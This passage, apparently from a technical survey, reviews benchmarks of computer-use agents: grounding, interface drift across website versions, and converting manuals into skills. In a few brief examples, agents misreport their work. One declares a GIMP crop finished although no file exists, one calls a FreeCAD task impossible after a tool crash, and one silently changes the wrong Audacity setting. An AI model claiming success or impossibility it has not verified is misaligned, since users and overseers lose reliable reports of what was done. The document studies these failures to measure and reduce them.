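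The relational instructions replace the name with a position, so the large drops don't show that mentioning a position is harmful. Wang and colleagues did not test instructions that give both. Until someone does, the sensible approach to writing guidance is to keep the exact label and add the position.

These were small models tested only on web pages, but larger models also do poorly with positions. Jahin and Parvez (2026), in *GUI-Primitives*, wrote 994 instructions in pairs. Both instructions in a pair use the same screenshot and landmark, and only the relation differs, such as "left of" and "right of". Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest of 19 models, at 31.3%, and GPT-5 scored 26.5%. Depending on the relation, 60% to 92% of clicks landed on neither of the two candidate elements. When a click did land on a candidate, it was usually the correct one for left/right, above/below and nearest/farthest.

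Like the "Interactions" example, this suggests the models mostly understood the words but could not find the element. Drawing marks on the two candidates raised GPT-5's score from 30% to 87%, although Claude Opus 4.7 gained only nine points, which could be chance. The absolute scores need some caution because about 70% of the items use artificial screens, and every model's accuracy was close to zero on the real ones. Jahin and Parvez also had to shrink large screenshots before sending them to the commercial models, which may have made small targets harder to hit.

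An instruction may also describe only what a control is for. *MMBench-GUI* (2025) has two descriptions of each control: one gives its appearance and approximate location, and the other hints at its function. GUI-Owl-1.5-32B found 91.5% of Windows controls from the first kind of description and 68.8% from the second. The gap was much smaller on iPhones, where it found 97.1% and 90.6%. These results suggest that vague descriptions make controls harder to find, but the effect of location can't be separated from that of appearance because the first kind of description gives both.

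The scoring method matters here because an application may have two buttons that do the same thing. *Right Click, Wrong Box* (2026) compares the usual method, which accepts only clicks inside one marked box, with a check of what the click does. On 193 items where several elements had the same effect, models scored 28.5% to 35.2% by the usual method and at least 90.7% by the effect of the click. Across all items, scoring by effect raised accuracy by only about two points, because few items had such duplicates. When the instructions stated a user's goal instead of the text on the control, accuracy under the usual method fell by 10 to 16 points.

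This design is the right choice for deciding how to word a step, because each click takes few resources and each item has a matched version for comparison. It can't measure the effect of a missing step, since the target is already on the screen.

### Changing what the skills cover

*GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that work through the screen with agents that type commands in a command-line interface (CLI) on whole tasks. Both kinds of agent got the same 440 tasks in 18 applications, with the same starting files and the same automatic checks of the final state. The instructions described only the result to produce. The screen agents could not run code, and the command-line agents could change files only through skills from CLI-Anything, a project that packages applications as documented commands.

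The best screen agent, GPT-5.4, completed 59.1% of the tasks, and the best command-line agent, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex, completed 48.2%. The gap is larger when the same model uses both interfaces. GPT-5.4 completed 24.3% of the tasks with commands, and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 55.9% on the screen and 24.3% with commands.

Zhou and colleagues read 80 of the failed command-line runs and attributed 93.8% of them to gaps or faults in the skills. In one task, the agent had to relabel four objects in FreeCAD, a design program. The command tried to read FreeCAD's own file as if it were in another format and crashed, so the agent reported that the task was impossible. In another, the agent had to change the default sample format in Audacity, an audio editor. The skill had no command for that preference, so the agent chose a setting with a similar name and left the right one unchanged.

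To find all the gaps, the researchers had GPT-5.5 compare the code of every check with the code and documentation of the skills. It labelled each check "pass" if the skills could reliably produce the required result, "partial" if they could do so only in some cases, and "fail" if they could not produce it at all. It gave only 37.6% of the checks a "pass". GPT-5.5 then wrote or repaired the missing commands, tested their output against the real checks and updated the documentation, with a person approving each stage.

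After the repair, the skills could satisfy every check, and the same agent completed 69.3% of the tasks, up from 48.2%. It also took 163 seconds per task, down from 188. The largest gains were in Zotero and Obsidian, two programs for organising references and notes, where success rose from 22.4% to 81.6%. Results got slightly worse for text documents, by about three tasks, and for spreadsheets, by about two, but these drops could be due to chance.

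The repair used the same checks that later scored the agent. A developer writing skills for real users has no list of everything those users will need, so the repaired skills might do much worse on new tasks. Zhou and colleagues therefore treat 69.3% as an upper bound, not a fair result for command-line agents. A fairer test would repair the skills on one set of tasks and measure success on another.

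Even when it had a command for every step (full coverage), the agent failed 30.7% of the tasks. It still had to choose the right commands and combine them correctly.

A missing command is also a more serious problem than a missing line in a manual. The rules did not let the command-line agents work around it, whereas a screen agent with incomplete instructions can open menus until it finds the control. Varying skill coverage is therefore most useful for deciding which commands to build. To measure the effect of gaps in written instructions, it is better to vary the instructions themselves.

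### Adding the steps to the instructions

Zhou and colleagues also added detail to the instructions for 176 of the screen tasks. One original instruction was to create three named tracks in Audacity and save the project. The longer version added the menu path for creating a track (Tracks > Add New > Mono Track), the steps for renaming it, and the shortcut for saving.

GPT-5.4 completed 59.7% of the tasks with the original instructions and 60.2% with the longer ones, a difference of one task. But the average time per task fell by a fifth, from 397 to 315 seconds. GPT-5.4 could probably find most of these routes on its own, so the longer instructions mainly saved it time searching.

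The experiment is too small to rule out a modest effect on success. If one task in five had a different outcome under the two sets of instructions, the 95% margin of error for the difference in success rates would be about 6.6 percentage points.

*How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) also found that detailed instructions had little effect on success. In 1,859 matched pairs of runs, agents succeeded 639 times with detailed instructions and 655 times with concise ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With detailed instructions, however, they covered three percentage points more of the required path and strayed from it less often.

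A full demonstration made a much larger difference in *ShowUI-Aloha* (2026). That agent follows a recording of a person doing the task. Without the recording, it completed 11 of 30 OSWorld tasks (36.7%), down from 19 (63.3%). A recording contains far more than a few menu paths, and an agent designed to follow one may be especially dependent on it.

### Removing only the location

No published study appears to have measured how success on whole tasks changes when only the location of a control is removed from otherwise complete instructions. Zhou and colleagues added menu paths, the order of actions, dialog confirmations and exact names together. *ShowUI-Aloha* removes the entire demonstration. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) compares three runs before and three after someone clarifies an instruction, but a clarification can change the stated goal as well as the steps for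 reaching it.

*IGG* (2026) tests the related skill of grounding when the agent has to interact with the screen because visibility is limited. Further training raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 40.0% to 59.2%. That comparison changes the model, not the instruction, so it doesn't measure how much omitting a location lowers accuracy.

The missing experiment would start with complete instructions and delete only the phrases that give each control's location. It would need to separate deletions that leave every step in place from those that also remove a step. If the New Comment button is already visible, deleting "at the right end of the toolbar" removes no steps, so it mostly tests grounding. If the button is on a closed tab, deleting "on the Review tab" also removes the step of opening that tab, so it tests whether the agent knows or can discover how to reach the button.

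Such a study should record time and the number of actions as well as success, because an agent may find the control anyway after a long search. It would also need about 850 pairs of runs to reduce the margin of error to three percentage points, if one task in five changed outcome between the two versions.

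## Testing agents on changed versions of an interface

People who update an application usually keep giving their agent the same requests, with no new instructions. To measure how the update affects the agent, a test has to keep the task and data the same and change only the interface. This is hard to do on the live web, where a new version replaces the old one and the content changes too.

### Three websites in six versions

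For *TIMEWARP*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) built their own versions of three websites. They made an encyclopedia from Simple English Wikipedia articles, a news site from Wikinews articles, and a shop with about 1.18 million products from Amazon. Each site has six versions, which have different front ends but share the same data. Versions 1 to 5 imitate successive periods of web design, from 2001 to 2025 for the encyclopedia. Version 6 is a plain design that belongs to no period.

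The versions differ in several ways:

- The oldest encyclopedia has its search box at the bottom of the page and accepts only exact titles. Later versions put the box at the top and suggest titles as the user types.
- On version 5 of the news site, the user has to click a search icon before typing a query.
- The three oldest shops put product details on separate pages, while versions 4 and 5 put them in tabs on the product page.
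- Version 5 of the shop shows pop-up advertisements.

Moving the search box is appearance drift, and adding a click before the search is workflow drift. Most new versions combine the two, so a lower score doesn't show which one caused the drop. The sites also differ in how much they change. The average shop page has between 4 and 35 interactive elements, depending on the version, while the average encyclopedia page has between 329 and 398.

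Each of the 231 goals applies to all six versions, which makes 1,386 tasks. One goal is to count the sound bars that cost less than $150. Another is to order a small black player for mini vinyl records and report the confirmation code. Programs check the answers to 229 of the goals, and an AI judge checks the other two. Most goals involve finding information, so the results may not carry over to editing documents or changing settings.

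Ishmam and Marino reconstructed the old designs from archived pages with the help of coding agents. They had to infer the design of the 2001 encyclopedia's article page from that of its front page.

### How much the scores vary

The measure of sensitivity to the version is the spread, which is the best version's score minus the worst's:

$$\Delta v = \max_v S_v - \min_v S_v$$

Here $S_v$ is the percentage of test goals that the agent completes on version $v$. The table shows results for Qwen-3 VL 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters that can read text and images. The model received each page as HTML, an accessibility tree, or a screenshot with a numbered mark on each element.

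| Input | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | Version 5 | Version 6 | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTML | 27.8% | 23.3% | 22.6% | 24.6% | 20.4% | 27.2% | 7.4 |
| Accessibility tree | 20.7% | 22.0% | 24.6% | 27.5% | 19.4% | 23.9% | 8.1 |
| Marked screenshot | 2.6% | 4.5% | 7.8% | 21.4% | 14.2% | 21.0% | 18.8 |

The model did worst on the three oldest designs when it was given marked screenshots. Old pages tend to have simple code but an awkward layout, which may be why the results with text inputs show no such pattern. Several models never found the search box at the bottom of the oldest encyclopedia and kept clicking on things that did nothing.

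A small spread is good only if the scores are high. With unmarked screenshots, the spread was 1.0 point, but the model completed 0.6% of the tasks, probably because it had to refer to elements by number and the screenshots showed no numbers.

The evidence that images make an agent more sensitive to the interface version comes from two closely related models, the Qwen model and a variant of it that reasons at length before acting. The variant had a spread of 11.0 with marked screenshots, compared with 4.8 and 7.1 with text. Google's Gemma-3 12B, however, had nearly the same spread with marked screenshots (7.4) as with HTML (7.2) or the accessibility tree (6.5).

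People scored 97.1% on every version, but they first attempted each goal on one version chosen at random, then retried only the ones they had missed, and some harder ones, on all six. The result is good evidence that the goals are achievable, but weaker evidence that a redesign has no effect on people, because they tried the easy goals on only one version.

### How much of the spread could be chance

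Scores would differ a little even if all six versions were equally hard, because an agent can reach a goal on one attempt and fail on the next. In one run, an agent worked out that the site had exactly one article on Morocco from 2009 but answered "Two".

The number of test goals determines how large these chance differences can be. Ishmam and Marino used 768 tasks for training, or 128 goals on each of six versions. That leaves 103 test goals per version, which is consistent with the human score of 97.1% (100 out of 103). The agents attempted each test goal three times, for a total of 309 runs per version.

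Let $q_i$ be the agent's chance of completing goal $i$, $p$ the average of these chances, $n$ the number of goals and $r$ the number of runs per goal. If each version had its own set of goals, the variance of a version's score would be

$$\sigma^2_{\text{different}} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{n} + \frac{\mathrm{E}[q(1-q)]}{nr}$$

The first term comes from the luck of getting easy or hard goals. When every version has the same goals, this luck affects all the scores equally and cancels out when they are compared. Only the variation between runs remains:

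$$\sigma^2_{\text{same}} = \frac{\mathrm{E}[q(1-q)]}{nr} \le \frac{p(1-p)}{nr}$$

With $p = 0.24$, $n = 103$ and $r = 3$, $\sigma_{\text{same}}$ is at most 2.4 percentage points. Among six equally hard versions, the gap between the best and worst scores averages about $2.5\sigma$ and exceeds $4\sigma$ about one time in twenty. Chance alone could therefore produce an average gap of up to 6 points, and occasionally a gap of 10 points.

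Those figures are upper limits, which apply if all goals are equally hard for the agent. If differences in difficulty account for half the total variance $p(1-p)$, the figures fall to about 4 and 7 points. If each version used different goals, they would be about 9 and 14 points.

The spreads of 7.4 and 8.1 with text inputs could thus be mostly chance. The spread of 18.8 with marked screenshots is too large for that, because the same calculation with the lower average score for marked screenshots gives an upper limit of about 7 points. Chance also tends to produce a larger spread over six versions than a difference between two, so a spread and a difference shouldn't be compared directly.

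An average can also hide changes that cancel out, as with the restyled pages in GUI-Perturbed. To catch these, Ishmam and Marino counted the goals that an agent completed on at least one version of the interface and failed on at least one other. These made up 75.3% of goals for Qwen-3 4B, a small text-only model. They attribute such failures to the interface version.

But luck could produce almost the same number. An agent with a 20.4% chance of completing every goal, which was this model's average, would have mixed results on about 75% of the goals if it tried each one once on six identical versions. A count like this needs a baseline from repeated runs on a single version.

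### What happens after training on one version

The table shows Qwen-3 4B's scores after training on different sets of interface versions. The model received the accessibility tree as input, and none of the test goals had appeared in its training.

| Versions used in training | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | Version 5 | Version 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 18.4% | 19.4% | 20.7% | 18.8% | 23.0% |
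| Version 1 | 23.0% | 19.1% | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.7% | 12.9% |
| Version 5 | 13.6% | 18.8% | 15.5% | 16.8% | 20.1% | 17.8% |
| Versions 1 to 5 | 31.7% | 30.4% | 31.7% | 31.3% | 31.0% | 29.7% |
| All six | 39.8% | 35.6% | 40.8% | 36.6% | 34.9% | 38.5% |

Training on version 1 alone raised the score on version 1 by one point and lowered the score on version 5 by about nine. The drop from 23.0% to 9.7% is too large to be due to chance. As with GPT-5 and Word's comment command in the diary study, what the model had learned from one interface interfered with its use of another.

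Ishmam and Marino conclude that agents fail more often the more an interface changes. The scores of Qwen-3 4B fall steadily from version 1 to version 5, but those of Llama-3.1 8B, another small model, don't. After training on version 1, Llama scored 18.1% on that version, 17.8% on version 4 and 7.1% on version 5. Version 5 has the pop-ups and the hidden search box, so particular features may matter more than the number of years between designs.

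### Teaching one plan on every version

A recording of someone's clicks on one version is of little use for training on another. A plan can be more general. "Search for the article and note its date" applies to every version of the news site, whereas "click the box at the top right" may not. Ishmam and Marino used this idea to produce training examples for all six versions:

1. Three AI models draft a plan from the goal and its correct answer.
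2. A person refines the plan while using one version of the site. They add checkpoints and leave out anything that applies only to that version.
3. GPT-5, acting as the teacher, carries out the plan on each version. At every step it writes down its reasoning, its plan, notes to remember and an action.
4. A checker discards the runs that end with a wrong answer.
5. The smaller model, called the student, learns to reproduce the teacher's full response at each step.

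In ordinary imitation training, the student learns only the actions. Here it minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathrm{E}\left[\log \pi(y_t \mid h_t)\right]$$

where $y_t$ is the whole response at step $t$ and $h_t$ is the history up to that step, including the current page.

The teacher succeeded in 757 of the 768 training tasks (98.6%). The published procedure gives it the correct answer along with the plan, so this figure doesn't show how well GPT-5 would do on a changed website with only a plan to follow. In a small trial where people hadn't refined the plans, the teacher succeeded in 60% to 70% of tasks. Refining a plan took a person 27 seconds per goal in a trial with 20 goals, compared with nearly two minutes for ordinary annotation.

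Training on all six versions raised Qwen-3 4B's average score from 20.4% to 37.7%. Much of the gain came from learning the full response. The model scored 18.5% when it copied only the actions from the same six versions, and 27.4% when it also learned the reasoning. The full method raised Llama-3.1 8B's score from 0.7% to 27.0%, but the score of a Qwen-3 4B variant that reasons at length before acting fell slightly, from 28.8% to 27.4%.

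The training did not make Qwen-3 4B's scores more even across versions. The spread was 4.5 points before training and 5.8 after, a difference that could be due to chance. The test also did not measure how the model would handle a redesign, because the model had trained on all six versions.

#### Versions left out of training

To see how the student models handled an unfamiliar interface, the researchers trained them on versions 1 to 5 and tested them on version 6. Qwen-3 4B scored 29.7%, compared with 23.0% without training and 12.9% or 17.8% after training on a single version. Training on the five versions raised Llama-3.1 8B's score from 0.8% to 26.2%, but lowered the score of Qwen-3 4B's reasoning variant from 29.5% to 27.9%.

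The improvement in two of the three models is encouraging, but its cause is uncertain because training on five versions also gave the students about five times as many examples as training on one. Version 6 is also a plain design, so it resembles a simplified version of the site more than the site's next commercial redesign.

Ishmam and Marino give a theoretical reason to expect variety to help. Suppose a student trains on $k$ versions, with $M$ examples from each. With high probability, its expected loss on a new version, $L_{\text{new}}$, is limited by its training loss $\hat L$ and two further terms:

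$$L_{\text{new}} \le \hat L + \frac{C}{\sqrt{kM}} + \frac{C}{\sqrt{k}}$$

Adding examples from the same version reduces only the middle term, while adding versions reduces both. The constant $C$ is too large for the formula to predict an actual score. The proof also assumes that versions are independent random draws, although a real redesign usually starts from the previous version.

#### Training on one version after another

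A company might prefer to train its agent on each new version as it appears. The researchers tried a short form of this, training Qwen-3 4B and Llama-3.1 8B first on version 6 and then on version 1. The models' scores on version 6 fell after the second round of training. This may be catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses an earlier skill while learning a new one.

The experiment went from a newer design to an older one, the reverse of a normal update, but it is a reason to keep examples from earlier versions in the training set while some users still have them.

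### Results for stronger models

The models in TimeWarp have at most 12 billion parameters and are far weaker than current commercial agents. TimeWarp uses open models because training them required access to the weights. A frontier model's performance might vary much less between versions, since it can reason better about an unfamiliar page and has probably encountered more designs in training. There is little published evidence either way for agents that use successive versions of an application through its screen.

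In *OpenApps*, Ullrich, Su and colleagues (2025) tested seven agents, including Claude and OpenAI models. They built six simple applications, including a calendar and a messenger, and ran 15 short tasks such as adding "buy milk" to a to-do list. Eight variations changed the applications' appearance or content, for example with a dark theme, a hard-to-read font, German text or deliberately misleading descriptions.

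Success rates for many of the agents varied by more than 50% between variations. Kimi-VL-3B, a small open model, ranged from 63% to 4%. An ordinary update may not cause such extremes, because it seldom adds misleading text. The tasks are also so short that the test covers appearance drift much better than workflow drift.

Comparing repeated runs is more widely useful. Ullrich and colleagues measured how much an agent's results varied across runs on one fixed version and across runs on all versions combined. Results were fairly stable within a version, so most of the large swings between versions were probably not due to chance.

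### Pop-ups, delays and other disturbances

*RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran seven agent systems on 207 web and phone tasks, with and without temporary disturbances such as pop-ups, slow loading, incoming calls and fake search bars. Six used GPT-5.5 and the seventh used Claude Opus 4.8, the most recent commercial models in the studies covered here. Newer models have since replaced both, but these two are much closer to current agents than the models in TimeWarp.

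Every system did worse with the disturbances, with relative drops in success ranging from 13.8% to 78.6%. The strongest system's success rate fell from 85.6% to 71.4%. The 78.6% figure is imprecise because it comes from a phone agent that completed 14 of 35 tasks without the disturbances and three with them.

These scores count a task as completed if any of three attempts succeeds, which makes an agent look more reliable than it is. If every task had the same chance of success on every attempt, the strongest system's scores would imply a single-attempt success rate of 48% without disturbances and 34% with them. That is a relative drop of 28%, compared with 17% in the published scores.

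Some kinds of disturbance were more harmful than others:

| Type of disturbance | Relative drop in success |
|---|---|
| Timing, such as delays and interruptions | 35.3% |
| Misleading or contradictory content | 26.7% |
| Controls that respond unexpectedly | 23.1% |
| Visual changes | 16.0% |

The table suggests that a new colour scheme may do less harm than slower pages or a button that works differently. It can't show how agents would handle a command that has moved to another menu, because in this test the original route still exists and the agent only has to get past the disturbance. Each run had a limit of ten steps. People finished a sample of the disturbed tasks within that limit, but an agent that wastes several steps on a pop-up may fail by running out.

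The disturbances also made agents less safe. The share of runs in which the Claude agent avoided unsafe actions and consequences fell from 98.6% to 78.6%. If a software update had a similar effect, counting only completed tasks would not reveal the drop in safety.

An earlier test, *GUI-Robust* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2025), uses recorded screenshots of everyday problems in Windows applications and on websites. It has 200 tasks that each contain one of seven problems: an action that has no effect, a login page, a CAPTCHA, an advertisement, a cookie notice, a slow page or a lost connection. The correct response may be to wait or to ask a person for help.

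UI-TARS-1.5-7B completed 21.61% of the normal tasks and 4.73% of the tasks with problems. When a login page appeared unexpectedly, it kept trying to open the website. GPT-4o completed almost none of either kind, mainly because it was poor at locating controls.

The two sets contain different tasks, so the fall from 21.61% to 4.73% doesn't measure the effect of the problems alone. Only one recorded sequence of actions counts as correct, so an agent that closed a pop-up in another valid way would fail. The result is relevant to an update that adds a login page or a consent notice, but it doesn't measure whether an agent can find a control that has moved.

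### The same application with another user's content

Two people can have the same version of an application and still see very different screens. In *Can Agents Work for Everyone?*, Park, Shim and Gong (2026) measured how much this affects phone agents. They filled ten applications, including Reddit, Spotify and WeChat, with content for ten invented users without changing the applications' structure. Six open models, the largest with 30 billion parameters, then attempted 120 tasks for each user.

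Average success ranged from 43.8% to 53.1% across users. Some tasks had a different target for each user, such as a post from that user's own feed. On the tasks where all users had the same target, the gap between the highest and lowest user averages was 6.9 points. With 60 such tasks per user, chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

Each model completed about half of its tasks, but succeeded for all ten users on only 17% to 26% of task types. A team that tests an agent on one demonstration account could therefore be misled about how it will perform for customers.

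Park and colleagues also divided the tasks into subgoals. The agents' completion rate for subgoals was about 12 percentage points lower on screens with the user's own content than on screens that were the same for everyone. In one failed run, an agent looking for a Reddit post opened another with a similar title instead of scrolling down to the right one.

The different content may be only part of the cause of that gap. On the personal screens, the agent often had to pick one item from a long list, while on the shared screens it often only had to tap a fixed button. Picking from a list could be harder even if every user had the same list.

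The main lesson for testing software updates is to keep the account's content the same before and after the update. Otherwise, a new message or a reordered feed could look like an effect of the new version.

In the same study, increasing the number of users in the training data from one to eight, with the same number of practice runs, raised success on new users by 8.6 points. This supports the idea that variety itself helps. The TimeWarp results could not separate the effect of variety from that of the amount of data. But the researchers chose the training tasks partly from earlier results on the test users, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere.

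### Testing a real update

The most direct way to study updates is to test agents on real releases. *A Decade in a Day* (2026) compares four releases of six applications, using the same tasks, starting files, time limit and checks for each. Its agents work through each release's programmatic interface, so the results don't measure how well an agent copes with a changed screen. The same design would work for a computer-use agent if the old releases still ran.

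Comparing an agent's results on two releases of an interface shows whether its success rate changed, but usually not which interface change was responsible. For *WebPageBench*, Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues (2026) built mock websites in which a single control can be replaced while the request and the check for success stay the same. For example, a pop-up calendar can become a field for typing the date. Of the 87 altered tasks, 82 change exactly one control. The published scores combine original and altered tasks, so they don't yet show which replacements cause the most trouble.

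Both designs could test a change like the one *SKILL.nb* (2026) describes in GitLab, a service for managing code, where a separate History button replaced the link for opening the commit history. Running the agent on the old and new releases would show whether it still succeeds, while replacing only the link would show whether that change is enough to make it fail.

Someone preparing for an update can do a smaller version of this by running the same tasks on the old and new releases, with identical copies of the data and several attempts at each task. Repeating the whole set on the old release would show how much the score varies when nothing has changed. With 100 tasks, three attempts at each, and an agent that succeeds 80% of the time, a difference of up to about six points between releases could be chance.

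Results for individual tasks are often more useful than the average. If a task succeeded three times on the old release and failed three times on the new one, the update probably affected it. Even if every attempt had a 50% chance of success, this pattern would appear by chance in only one or two tasks in 100. These tasks are worth rerunning and examining first, starting with the screenshots around the step where the old and new runs begin to differ.

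## Turning manuals and tutorials into instructions an agent can follow

Most widely used applications have a manual, and the web has tutorials for many common tasks, but giving an agent the page that explains a missing step may do little to improve its performance. In *MMG2Skill*, Che, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, on 40 OSWorld tasks with and without a guide. The average score was 42.74 out of 100 without a guide and 42.79 with one.

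A guide can still help an agent if a person or a model first converts it into a form that suits the agent. The four main ways to do this differ in who converts the guide and when.

| Approach | When the work happens | What the agent gets | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convert a guide into a skill and revise it | Before the first attempt and after each failure | An editable skill | Up to five attempts, with a review and a rewrite between them |
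| Retrieve manual sections and write a plan | Before each task | A fixed list of steps | A planning call per task, plus about $38 and 47 hours on three high-end GPUs per application if the agent also trains on the manual |
| Search for a tutorial | During the task, when the agent is unsure | A short text answer | An extra action and model call per search |
| Build a skill library by hand | Before anyone uses the agent | Ready-made procedures with blanks to fill in | Expert time to write and maintain hundreds of skills |

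### Why a raw guide doesn't help

The guides in Che and colleagues' test were real web pages, mainly product documentation and how-to articles, and averaged about 137,000 characters and nine images per task. Such a page may explain several related procedures, and it includes navigation links unrelated to the task. It is written for a reader who starts from a particular screen. Its troubleshooting advice is written for a reader who has followed the earlier steps, so it can mislead an agent that has already departed from those steps.

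A person skips what doesn't apply and remembers which steps are done, but the agent has to sort through the page again at every step. Although the prompt told the agents to ignore irrelevant parts and to expect differences in version and layout, the average didn't improve.

These explanations are plausible, but the experiment didn't test them separately. Cutting each page down to the relevant paragraphs, without rewriting them, would show how much of the problem comes from length. In the GUITAR study, guidance on a few difficult screens helped agents but guidance on every screen made them perform worse, which suggests that length is part of the problem.

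The raw guide raised Kimi-K2.6's score by five points and lowered the scores of Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 by about 2.5 points each. Each of the 40 tasks is worth 2.5 points, so these are differences of only one or two tasks, and none means much by itself.

### Converting the guide into a skill

In Che and colleagues' system, which is also called MMG2Skill, a model rewrites the guide as one or more skills before the agent starts. Each skill has four parts. For the earlier example of adding a comment in a word processor, they might be:

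- **The procedure:** select the sentence, open the Review tab, click New Comment and type the text.
- **When it applies:** a document is open and the user has permission to edit it.
- **What should appear:** an empty comment box in the margin, with the cursor inside it.
- **How to recover:** if the text went into the document instead, undo the typing and select the sentence again.

The four parts describe the content of a skill more than its layout. In practice, a skill is a text file with a name, a short description, numbered steps and an expected result. Each step contains one action, and some include an image from the guide.

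The table gives the average scores of the six models on the desktop tasks.

| What the agent received | Attempts allowed | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No guide | 1 | 42.74 |
| Raw guide | 1 | 42.79 |
| Converted skill | 1 | 51.08 |
| Converted skill with revisions | Up to 5 | 55.67 |

The first-attempt score of 51.08 is the fairest one to compare with the no-guide score, because the agent had one try in both cases. By that measure, conversion raised the score by 8.3 points, or about three more tasks out of 40 for each model.

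That gain is too large to be explained by random variation between runs. Che and colleagues repeated their tests with three of the models, and desktop scores for the same model and method typically differed by about three points between runs. If the other models vary as much, the difference between two six-model averages has a 95% margin of error of about 2.6 points. This margin covers only repeated runs of the same 40 tasks, so the gain could be larger or smaller on other tasks.

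The test may favour skills in two ways. First, Che and colleagues attribute much of the desktop gain to how easily written instructions turn into typed commands, so an agent that can't use a command line may gain less. Second, each attempt was limited to 15 steps. When Zhou and colleagues added menu paths to their instructions, GPT-5.4's success rate barely changed, but the model finished a fifth sooner. Under a tight step limit, a shorter route can turn a failure into a success, so the gain might shrink if the agent had 100 steps.

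### Revising the skill after a failure

A guide can be correct and still omit something that the agent needs. MMG2Skill looks for such gaps by letting the agent try the task and then examining the record:

1. The agent attempts the task with the current skills in its context.
2. The same model, now acting as an analyser, reads the task and the record of the attempt. It lists what worked and what went wrong, and judges the result a likely success, a likely failure or uncertain. It doesn't see the benchmark's score.
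3. If the result is a likely success, the process stops.
4. Otherwise the model rewrites the skills and the agent tries again, up to a total of five attempts.

In symbols, the skills for attempt $n+1$ are

$$S_{n+1} = \text{Refine}(G, g, S_n, \rho_1, \ldots, \rho_n)$$

where $G$ is the original guide, $g$ is the task, $S_n$ is the current set of skills and $\rho_1$ to $\rho_n$ are the diagnoses so far. Keeping all the diagnoses makes it less likely that a new edit will undo an earlier repair. The model's instructions also tell it to rewrite a faulty step instead of adding a warning after it, because long skills are harder to follow.

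One task was to start GIMP, an image editor, from the command line and crop the top 20% off a picture. On the first attempt, the agent issued the command and declared the task finished, but the new file didn't exist. The failure was silent, and the skill had left out the result the agent should expect. The revised skill added steps to wait longer and then list the file to confirm that it was there, and the second attempt succeeded.

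Revision raised the average from 51.08 to 55.67, but some of that gain may come from having more attempts. An agent that retried with an unchanged skill would also succeed sometimes, and Che and colleagues don't report how much that would raise the score. When they gave Kimi-K2.6 and Qwen3.6-Plus the raw guide, the same number of attempts and the earlier diagnoses, both scored lower than with the full system. This suggests that lessons help more when written into skills than when added to a growing list of notes, but it doesn't separate the effect of revising the skills from that of converting the guide into skills.

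The agent also revised and used each skill on the same task, so the experiment didn't test whether a revised skill works on a similar task later, which a company would want to know.

#### What still goes wrong

The causes of failure on the desktop tasks varied by model. Claude Opus 4.6's failures were split fairly evenly between a wrong approach, a wrong diagnosis and wrong information in the skill. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro more often got stuck in loops or made grounding errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to stop too early, and its analyser then missed or misread the problem. Agents seldom failed only because they ignored the skill.

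The analyser is a weak point because it decides when to stop. On desktop tasks, about a quarter of the attempts it judged likely successes scored zero, and the share was nearly half for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one task, the agent had to package an essay for submission. It created an archive containing the essay and a PDF copy. The analyser found no problems, but the attempt scored zero on the official check. Developers who can reliably check the final file should do that instead of relying on the analyser's judgement.

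The process took an average of 2.35 attempts per desktop task. Stopping early used 42% fewer model calls than five full attempts would have, but still far more than a single attempt. The extra calls make more sense for a task that the agent will repeat many times.

### Writing a plan from the manual

MMG2Skill starts with a guide already matched to the task, while MAGE, the system in *Adaptation of Computer Use Agents to New Software with User Manuals* (Yoon, Park and colleagues, 2026), starts with the whole manual. MAGE divides the manual into sections and converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a task arrives, MAGE converts it in the same way and retrieves the five closest sections.

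A planning model, Qwen3.6 (27 billion parameters), then reads the task, those sections and a screenshot of the starting screen. It writes a short numbered plan that names buttons and keyboard shortcuts. The agent is a smaller model, either UI-TARS-1.5 (7 billion parameters) or EvoCUA (8 billion). It chooses each action based on the current screen, but the plan doesn't change during the task.

Without a plan, UI-TARS-1.5 repeated the same three clicks 16 times in one spreadsheet task, using 48 of its 50 steps, and failed. MAGE retrieved manual sections with titles such as "Numbers as Text" and "Leading Zeroes". The resulting plan included pressing Ctrl+1, which opens the Format Cells dialog, and the agent finished in five steps.

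The planner also wrote a plan for this task without the manual. With that plan, the agent opened the same dialog with the mouse and finished in seven steps. So the plan let the agent complete the task, and the manual's shortcut saved two more steps.

A fixed plan has to be right from the start because nothing in the system corrects it, though an agent with a bad plan can still react to what it sees. People checked 47 plans for spreadsheet tasks and found that 72% followed a correct procedure and 77% were practical to carry out.

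### Training on tasks taken from the manual

MAGE also uses the manual to train the agent, without recordings of people doing tasks:

1. GPT-5.4 reads a section and writes up to two practice tasks with plans. If a task needs existing data, such as a column of numbers to format, it also writes a setup task that creates the data.
2. The agent attempts each task several times in the real application, with the plan in its context.
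3. GPT-5.4 judges each attempt from its last five screenshots.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the actions in the better attempts more likely.

A failed attempt earns a reward of zero. A successful one that takes $T$ steps earns

$$R = 1 + 0.1 \times \frac{T_{\max} - T}{T_{\max} - T_{\min}}$$

where $T_{\max}$ and $T_{\min}$ are the longest and shortest attempts at that task. The training then compares each reward with the average for the same task:

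$$A = \frac{R - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Suppose the agent tries a task three times, succeeding in 20 steps, succeeding in 40 and failing after 50. The rewards are 1.10, 1.03 and 0, and the values of $A$ are about 0.77, 0.64 and −1.41. The training reinforces both successes, the shorter one slightly more, and discourages the actions in the failure. MAGE leaves out tasks where every attempt earns the same reward, because there is nothing to compare.

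For Calc, the spreadsheet program in LibreOffice, this process produced 228 practice tasks and 1,665 attempts. The AI judge makes mistakes, so some of the rewards are wrong. It agreed with OSWorld's checks on 91 of 114 runs.

#### What plans and training each contribute

The table shows UI-TARS-1.5's success rate on the 47 Calc tasks in OSWorld.

| | Without a plan | With a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.47% | 25.53% |
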